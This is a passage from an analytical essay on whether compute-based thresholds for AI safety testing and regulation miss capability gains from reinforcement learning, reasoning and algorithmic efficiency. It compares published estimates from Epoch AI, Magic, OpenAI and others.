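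Fixed legal thresholds would not have detected the improvement either. If P is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a round figure for a model of GPT-4's size, o3's total is 4 × 10^25, and all three OpenAI models fall between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. European law would already have covered GPT-4o, so the regulator would have seen no new crossing when o3 arrived.

### Did capabilities accelerate?

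Three OpenAI models are a small sample, but Epoch AI found signs of a broader change. Its April 2026 study examined whether progress on four measures had sped up.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | many benchmarks combined | acceleration |
| METR's 50% time horizon | the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | acceleration |
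| Combined maths index | several mathematics benchmarks | acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | machine-learning programming with five attempts and no outside tools | no acceleration |

Epoch AI built the maths index with a statistical model that estimates the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly as σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)). θ_i is the AI model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This puts AI models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. For the time horizon, the researchers used the logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon grows by the same factor each year.

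They then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at any date. The other five curved upward, ranging from a slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the researchers scored each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured their errors in predicting the following six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. To check the rankings, they removed single observations or blocks of data and saw whether a different curve ranked first.

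Across the three measures that showed an acceleration, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

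If progress has sped up two to three times, as estimated, a six-month testing interval now allows as much progress as 12 to 18 months did before reasoning models. A company could also miss the jump in level between two scheduled tests, because it arrives all at once.

The study gives good evidence of faster progress in mathematics and programming, the subjects of the three accelerating measures. RL works especially well in these subjects because a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warned that other subjects may not have sped up as much. The acceleration is relevant to hacking, which depends on programming skill, but it is weaker evidence of faster progress in biology. WeirdML V2 is a weak counterexample because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and developers have not focused their RL on tasks like its own, which allow few attempts and no tools.

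The study is less clear about the cause, because RL, inference compute and written reasoning all increased within the same few months and Epoch AI did not try to separate their effects. The timing is also approximate. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI presented o1. It dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

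*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. On this account, Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps also because of large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Kaplan's figures fit the first part of this argument. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year. Anthropic gained 10.5 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16 a year.

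### Can compute triggers be repaired?

Defenders of compute triggers can reply that RL was easy to overlook only while it used little compute. Redwood Research expected in 2025 that companies could soon use about 30 times as much RL compute as o3 had needed, and a model trained that way would set off every relative trigger in the table above. Lambert observed in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. A stage that uses so much compute leaves records that a company or regulator can check.

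In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo doubted whether the EU's phrase "cumulative compute" would cover the source of reasoning models' abilities. The European Commission's guidelines have since settled this for RL, but not for inference. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining in 2026 makes that less likely, but a trigger can miss gains from RL whether or not pretraining is improving.

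A company could have flagged o1 and o3 by tracking RL compute separately. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 would have exceeded all three companies' factors, although it less than doubled total training compute. Such a trigger would need a minimum amount of RL compute, because otherwise it would fire whenever a company enlarged a trivial RL run.

Counting RL compute helps less with a fixed threshold, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP even with RL included. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, according to a reply to backslashN. A company with better RL tasks could also make a large gain without a larger run. Redwood thought in 2025 that a shortage of useful training tasks was limiting RL more than compute was.

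The early safety frameworks also had time limits and, in OpenAI's case, a breakthrough clause. These could trigger testing after improvements outside pretraining, and would have worked better than the compute factors. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet eight months apart, so its six-month limit would have required comprehensive tests in that period, even though pretraining loss had not changed. OpenAI could reasonably have treated o1 as a major breakthrough, but the clause gave no way to measure one, so someone had to make that judgement.

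The false negative is therefore stronger evidence against using compute as the only trigger than against the 2023 and 2024 frameworks as a whole. It is a more serious problem for the California and New York laws, which have no such clause to cover a smaller model after a large gain from RL or inference.

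## Training an equally good model with less compute

Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its base model. Developers have also found ways to train a better base model with less compute. On September 8, 2026, Magic reported that one of its base models matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, using about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic then trained a second model with about ten times as much compute, and it had a lower loss than any publicly available base model. The first run cost about $0.5 million and the second about $4 million. Magic estimates that matching the second model with DeepSeek's methods would have cost more than $100 million.

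### Comparing models in bits per byte

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so their losses per token are not comparable. One model may treat "understanding" as a single token and make one difficult prediction. Another may split it into "understand" and "ing" and make a difficult prediction followed by an easy one, which lowers its average loss. Magic avoided this problem by measuring loss against the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

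bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the whole text) / number of bytes

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 bits per byte on a set of private code, so a program using its predictions could compress that code from the usual 8 bits per byte to about one-fortieth of its size. Magic's first model also scored 0.202, and its second scored 0.194.

Ten times the compute lowered the loss by only 0.008 bits per byte, or 4%. When loss falls this slowly with compute, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A measurement error of 0.001 bits per byte would change the estimated efficiency gain by about a third.

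Magic used test text that it had kept out of its training data. The test code came from its staff and other startups, and the test papers were recent research papers with few citations. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote worked solutions to private maths problems, and Magic kept the solutions with correct answers. Magic also removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data.

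The table shows how much compute each rival's methods need to reach the same loss as Magic's, as a multiple of the compute Magic's methods need. Kimi K2 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and Nemotron 3 Ultra from NVIDIA.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Worked maths solutions | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
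| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Maths papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |

Among the research papers, the gain against V4 Pro ranges from 21-fold in maths to 120-fold in computer science. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research and gave other subjects less weight, which probably explains part of the difference. The gain also depends on the comparison model. On worked maths solutions, it is 127-fold against one model and 15-fold against another. All these figures are well above the factors of two, four and six that companies chose for their triggers.

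### Both runs fall below 10^25 FLOP

V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Digital Applied, a digital agency, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4 Pro's pretraining was therefore about 3% below the European line of 10^25, and later training could have taken the total above it.

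One-fiftieth of V4 Pro's compute is 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Magic also describes its first run as about half of GPT-3's pretraining, which is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. By either estimate, the first run used less than 2% of the European threshold. The second run used 1.6 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold, so Magic could make it about five times larger and still stay below the threshold.

If the 50-fold gain also holds for the second run, matching it with the methods DeepSeek used for V4 Pro would have taken 8 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP. That figure would be the run's effective compute relative to those methods, and it is close to the American threshold of 10^26. The run's raw compute is well below the European threshold.

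Magic compared how well base models predict text, not how well finished models perform tasks. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro further to reason and follow instructions, and GPT-4o and o3 show that such training can add a lot of capability at nearly the same loss. Magic's result still shows that a company can produce a strong starting point for that training with far less compute than was assumed when the legal thresholds were set.

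### Why a 50-fold gap is not a yearly rate

The 50-fold gap mostly shows that DeepSeek and Magic had methods of different quality. DeepSeek released the first version of V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks*. Magic published its result four and a half months later, but had been developing its methods since at least 2024. If the whole gap were progress made in those four and a half months, efficiency would be improving about 34,000-fold a year.

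Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how large such differences are. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The period term captures progress the whole field shares, the developer term captures a company's own methods, and the remainder covers everything else about a model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, so if a company's models score 0.79 higher than others of the same size and date, its methods have the same effect as ten times the compute.

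Developers differed by up to 61-fold on this measure. Even within the same company and period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. A 50-fold gap between two companies is therefore large but not unprecedented. Shared progress was much smaller, at 7.5-fold between the first and last of the study's three periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart.

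The study also supports the original case for compute triggers, because compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the top-scoring models. However, its data end in March 2025, so it is a weaker guide to 2026, when Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP.

### Estimates from past models

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as the part of progress that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain.

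Ho and colleagues used this approach in 2024. They assumed that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, and replaced N and D in the scaling law with

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. Effective compute is proportional to N_eff × D_eff, so better methods multiply it by e^(a + b) each year. Ho and colleagues fitted a and b to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

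This is still the standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its range of 2- to 6-fold a year on a 2024 study. But the estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models and the recent work at Magic.

It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But companies with better methods often also have more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho discusses this problem in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and cites a criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

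Another method gives much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed benchmark score and fits a line to these records over time. If the record falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, efficiency has improved tenfold. The estimated gains are 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different scores are combined.

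These figures are higher partly because they include improvements made after pretraining. Companies catching up can also train on the outputs of stronger models, and some tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. There are few models at each score, so one unusual model can distort the trend. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

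The fast estimates are useful for judging how soon a fixed threshold will fail to cover models with a known capability. But a company at the frontier needs to know how much its own best methods have improved at the scale of its largest runs. Epoch AI explains the difference with distillation. A company whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP can distil that model into a copy that needs less compute, but distillation does not let it train a more capable model with the same 10^25 FLOP.

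Based on all this evidence, Epoch AI's best guess is a gain of about tenfold a year when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next. Tadepalli (2026) also notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

### Better text or better models?

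Patel and Han tried to separate the gains due to better training text from the gains due to better models and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text to represent that year's practice. They trained small models with combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

A model usually has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so comparing losses would have been unfair. Patel and Han used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text increased efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes increased it 3.7-fold.

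The gains from data and recipe were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, they reduced the compute needed for an equally good model about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of this reduction on a logarithmic scale.

The 2019 collection of training text contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

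Patel and Han warn that the split may be different for large models, because 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of the European threshold. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one has much more. Strict selection can also leave so little text that a large model must be trained on it repeatedly. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely.

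Their method also captures little of the benefit of changes that make large runs possible. A new design that keeps training from breaking down at 10^25 FLOP may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP. Under a compute trigger, the design's benefit then appears as growth in raw compute.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also finds slow progress at small scale. He studied a public contest to train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. With the training data held constant, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Including better data raised the rate to about 2.2-fold a year, but Gundlach attributes much of the difference to how developers used the data. For example, GPT-2's developers repeated a small collection of text many times when they could have gathered more.

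The experiments are good evidence that data contributed a large share of the gains in small models, but much weaker evidence about its share in frontier models.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the specific inventions behind the gains. They trained models with up to 29 million parameters and removed improvements one at a time to see how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. A company that multiplies separately measured gains could therefore overstate its effective compute.

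A 7.9-fold gain is also far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for about a decade of progress. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained models of different sizes, which is that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, while the LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of the largest training runs in 2017.

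The transformer's advantage grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. The new method can then match a run of size C with compute proportional to C^(a/b), so its efficiency gain grows as

C^(1 − a/b)

Gundlach and colleagues measured a = 0.067 for the LSTM and b = 0.093 for the transformer. The gain grows as C^0.28, so it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the old method's compute.

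They extended these curves to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two scale-dependent improvements: the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training text.

The total is uncertain because the 2023 budgets were over 10,000 times larger than those in the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly rate is less sensitive and would stay between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold.

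### Why one conversion factor is not enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that it is wrong to multiply raw compute by a single efficiency gain when improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better method adds nothing until the company has enough compute to use it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

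The table shows a milder invented case, in which the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the new run.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 |

Suppose a company must test a new model if its effective compute is at least four times that of the last model tested, which was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using the old method. Its engineers measure the new method at 10^23 FLOP, where experiments take little compute, and find a fourfold gain. They calculate that a planned run of 10^25 FLOP will have an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is only twice the old model's total, so the rule does not appear to require a test. But the gain at 10^25 FLOP is actually sixteenfold, which makes the effective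 compute 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or eight times the old total, so the company should have tested the model.

A company could also overstate its effective compute by assuming that gains measured in small training runs carry over to large ones. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do not help large ones, and Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps small runs but harms large ones. A company that made this mistake might test a model that had barely improved.

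Even the gains from well-known methods are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant twofold gain. Forethought points to two other papers. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates disagree, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

The result also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in size. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Relative triggers have the same problem. With the exponents above, a transformer developer that measured effective compute in LSTM terms would reach a fourfold increase after growing its raw compute only 2.7-fold, without any new methods. A company can reduce this problem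 by using a recent model as its reference.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, draws a stronger conclusion from this work. It argues that changes to the learning method, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, had probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Magic's result makes such a low figure harder to defend, because its methods are more than ten times as efficient as those of recent open-weight models, which already use the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs. Magic attributes the gain to dozens of smaller changes, but these include better data selection, and the post counts data separately.

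### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

News about AI becoming cheaper often refers to the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which depends mainly on the cost of running a model rather than training it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar numbers can hide this difference. It discusses one estimate of about threefold progress a year, which is close to the figure from Ho and colleagues but measures inference efficiency. The post attributes most of that gain to distillation from ever better large models.

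Distillation can make a model appear to need less compute to train and run. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which had to exist before DistilBERT could be made.

Reasoning models can improve training efficiency while making answers more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and maths benchmarks by as much as ordinary models would have with ten times the training compute. But their answers were much longer, and users had to pay for the extra tokens.

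A company can also train a smaller model on more data, which takes more training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on about 670 tokens for each active parameter, far more than would minimise training compute. With the scaling-law constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, a conventional model with 100 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as one with V4 Pro's 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens. The larger model would need about a quarter less training compute, but twice as much compute to generate each token. If this roughly holds for V4 Pro, DeepSeek's choice explains very little of Magic's 50-fold advantage.

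The price of training does not measure training efficiency directly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2, from seven years earlier, at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Its guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 and better use of that hardware a factor of 2.5. This leaves a factor of 40 for better methods and data, or about 1.7-fold a year. A developer that treated the whole fall in cost as an efficiency gain would calculate about 2.5-fold a year, because it would be counting cheaper chips as better algorithms.

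### What the estimates mean for a fourfold trigger

The table applies each estimate to a developer with a fourfold trigger on effective compute. The third column shows when the trigger fires if the developer's training runs do not grow. The last column shows how large a training run must be, relative to the last tested model's, for the trigger to fire one year later.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Trigger fires with constant compute after | Run that sets it off after one year |
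|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 35 months | 2.5 times as large |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 26 months | 2.1 times as large |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 22 months | 1.9 times as large |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 16 months | 1.4 times as large |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5-fold | 13 months | 1.1 times as large |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 7 months | 0.4 times as large |
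| MIRI, catch-up | 16- to 60-fold | 4 to 6 months | 0.07 to 0.25 times as large |

Under the low estimates, a developer needs noticeably larger runs to set off the trigger within a year, so it can still use raw compute as a rough warning. If the gain is more than fourfold, a run of the same size sets off the trigger without any warning from raw compute.

Underestimating the gain is more dangerous than overestimating it. If a developer with constant compute assumes that its methods improve 2.8-fold a year and schedules its next tests after 16 months, but they actually improve tenfold a year, its effective compute will have grown about 22-fold by the time it tests. If it assumes tenfold and the actual rate is 2.8-fold, it tests after seven months, when effective compute has grown only 1.9-fold, and wastes one round of tests. A developer that must schedule tests using a published figure should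 therefore choose one near Epoch AI's tenfold. The lower figures come mainly from old data or small models and leave out most gains after pretraining. MIRI's figures are less suitable for a company at the frontier because they describe how quickly others catch up.

A developer can get a better figure by comparing its new recipe with the scaling curve of its previous one, at a size as close as possible to that of the planned run. It should do this separately for subjects that matter to safety, because an average can hide a large gain. Magic's gain over V4 Pro was 21-fold on maths papers, which contains two complete fourfold steps, and 120-fold on computer science papers, which contains three.

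## OpenAI's pretraining record and the change of 2026

Magic's efficiency figures came from two training runs. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a longer record, the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. Loss fell slowly for more than three years and then much faster from early 2026. Pachocki published the figures to support common limits based on loss. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

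### Thirteen models, one set of code

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same code, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. It reports the loss as log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A loss of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the correct next token.

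The approximate losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
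| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki linked levels of loss to abilities. According to KIberblick's German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), fluent conversation emerged at GPT-3.5's level of loss, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

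GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although almost three years separate them. GPT-5.5 also scored about the same as GPT-4.5. According to thezvi, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

Part of the flat stretch may be due to OpenAI releasing new models built on old base models, which adds points to the record without new pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model. OpenAI's pretraining research could have advanced during those years without reaching a released model.

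### METR's two lines

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the models' losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed more than five years to get from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76.

The size of the change is uncertain because a line with one bend has four adjustable numbers (its height, its two slopes and the date of the bend), and there are only 13 points to fit it to, some of which probably share a base model. METR now estimates a four- to tenfold change, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

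Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. This was sensible, because the chart plots that model at a date before its release and the others at their release dates. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

The scaling law makes the bend in OpenAI's record, where loss starts to fall faster, more surprising. Under the law, if effective compute grows by the same factor each year, loss falls by a smaller amount each year. For example, if the reducible loss (the part above the minimum, E) starts at 0.5, α is 0.15 and effective compute grows ninefold a year, loss falls by 0.14 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.07 in the third.

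### Converting a fall in loss into compute

The scaling law gives the growth in effective compute for any fall in loss from L₁ to L₂, as it did for GPT-4o and o3:

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The answer depends heavily on E. As an illustration, take α = 0.15 and a fall of 0.05:

- If the reducible loss was 0.5, it is now 0.45. The ratio is 1.11, and raising it to the power 1/0.15 gives about 2-fold growth in effective compute.
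- If the reducible loss was 0.2, it is now 0.15. The ratio is 1.33, and the growth is about 6.8-fold.

The same fall in loss would therefore set off a fourfold trigger in one case but not the other. People outside OpenAI know only that E for its test code is below 0.732.

The next table converts METR's two rates, using a starting loss of 0.88 for both, close to GPT-4.5's. The last column shows the average growth over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model. The values of E and α are illustrative.

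| E | α | Yearly growth in effective compute at the old rate | Yearly growth at the new rate | Yearly average over the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.2-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.4-fold | 14-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.7-fold | 230-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.6-fold | 2,600-fold | 18-fold |

In the first three rows, average growth over the whole record is below ninefold, Anthropic's example of growth in a normal year. If α is near 0.15, OpenAI's slow years are at least as unusual as its fast year.

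Two figures from outside OpenAI suggest that α could be much lower on code. Magic's second run used about ten times as much compute as its first, but its loss on private code was only 4% lower. Redwood Research thought GPT-4.5 had about ten times the effective compute of earlier models, and GPT-4.5's loss was 3% below GPT-4o's. OpenAI then cut the loss by another 13%, from 0.876 to 0.76. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 4%, as in Magic's runs, that 13% cut is equivalent to increasing effective compute about 3,000-fold.

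No company makes its training runs 3,000 times larger in less than a year. Either OpenAI's loss falls more with added compute than these comparisons suggest, or its newer models predict this code better for reasons other than scale. GPT-4.5 is a doubtful guide to the effect of compute, because its training run may have been badly executed, which would make its improvement small for the compute used.

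OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by training several models of different sizes with the same method and fitting the curve, but the result would apply only to that method. A new method can have a different α, as the transformer did, and the multiple then shows only how much compute the old method would have needed.

### Is the bend a measurement artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company measured loss. thezvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out code is small. A small test set makes each figure less precise. But every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult passage affects them all, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of 13%.

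A systematic error would be more serious. If OpenAI's staff wrote the test code recently, newer models have an advantage because they have trained on more text about the same software tools. If AI agents wrote part of the code, newer models may also predict it better because their training data contain more code by similar agents. OpenAI could check for both problems by repeating the measurement on code from before 2022 and on ordinary prose.

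Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used three text mixtures (web pages, code and miscellaneous text), all dated after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture barely affected his main result on how loss relates to capability.

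Ivanov's result is somewhat reassuring, but each of his mixtures combined three datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were not always as strong. OpenAI used one small dataset from one company's codebase, and Magic's uneven gains across subjects show that progress on one kind of text can be much greater than progress on others.

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the record. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the switch from the cl100k tokenizer, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k. OpenAI lists GPT-4o among the models that use o200k, which has about twice as many different tokens as cl100k.

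A larger set of tokens usually splits the same code into fewer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If o200k produced 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.877 per old token, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.033 instead of 0.006. Failing to correct for the switch would therefore make OpenAI's progress before 2026 look too slow and the later acceleration too large.

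That switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain the fall in 2026. Another change of tokenizer could account for the whole drop in loss from 0.876 to 0.76 only if the new tokenizer split the same code into 15% more tokens, but new tokenizers usually have larger vocabularies, which produce fewer tokens. Reporting bits per byte, as Magic did, would settle the question.

According to METR, loss at Anthropic also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, although the change is less clear than at OpenAI. The two companies use different test data, so this is evidence that at least part of the acceleration is real.

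### Four explanations for a real change

The explanations make different predictions about training compute, timing and other companies. They can also be true together.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Loss falls as training FLOP rises, along the old curve | FLOP for each model |
| Better algorithms or data | Loss falls even when FLOP stays the same | Old and new methods compared at the same FLOP |
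| Help from AI systems | Progress per FLOP speeds up wherever researchers have good agents, and keeps speeding up as agents improve | Records of which improvements depended on agents |
| Two years of delayed research | A sudden fall, mainly at OpenAI, that slows when the backlog is used up | The date of each discovery, and the losses of models in 2027 |

Larger runs could account for the whole change if loss responds strongly to compute. With E at 0.4 and α at 0.15, the fall from 0.876 to 0.76 takes 6.4 times as much compute. If OpenAI had kept its pretraining runs at the same size for two years while the industry's grew fourfold a year, it could have caught up with a 16-fold increase. With E at 0.6 and the same α, the fall would take about 38 times as much compute, and at the response Magic measured, it would take thousands of times as much. Larger runs alone would not be enough in either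 of those cases.

**Better algorithms or data** would have to arrive unusually fast to account for the gain within nine months. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han found in small models, nine months of research yields a factor of only 1.6. Ordinary progress over a longer period can yield more. Two years at the 2.8-fold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues gives a factor of 7.8, enough for the 6.4-fold case without any increase in compute. The loss curve looks the same whether OpenAI used more compute or better methods.

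**AI assistance** has some support as an explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents as "meaningfully accelerating research progress" while people still set the priorities. The timing fits the later models better than the start of the bend, because OpenAI must have developed and trained a base model released in February 2026 largely in 2025, when its agents were weaker. Pachocki also wrote that a sudden series of fundamental pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, so the effect he expects is still mostly in the future.

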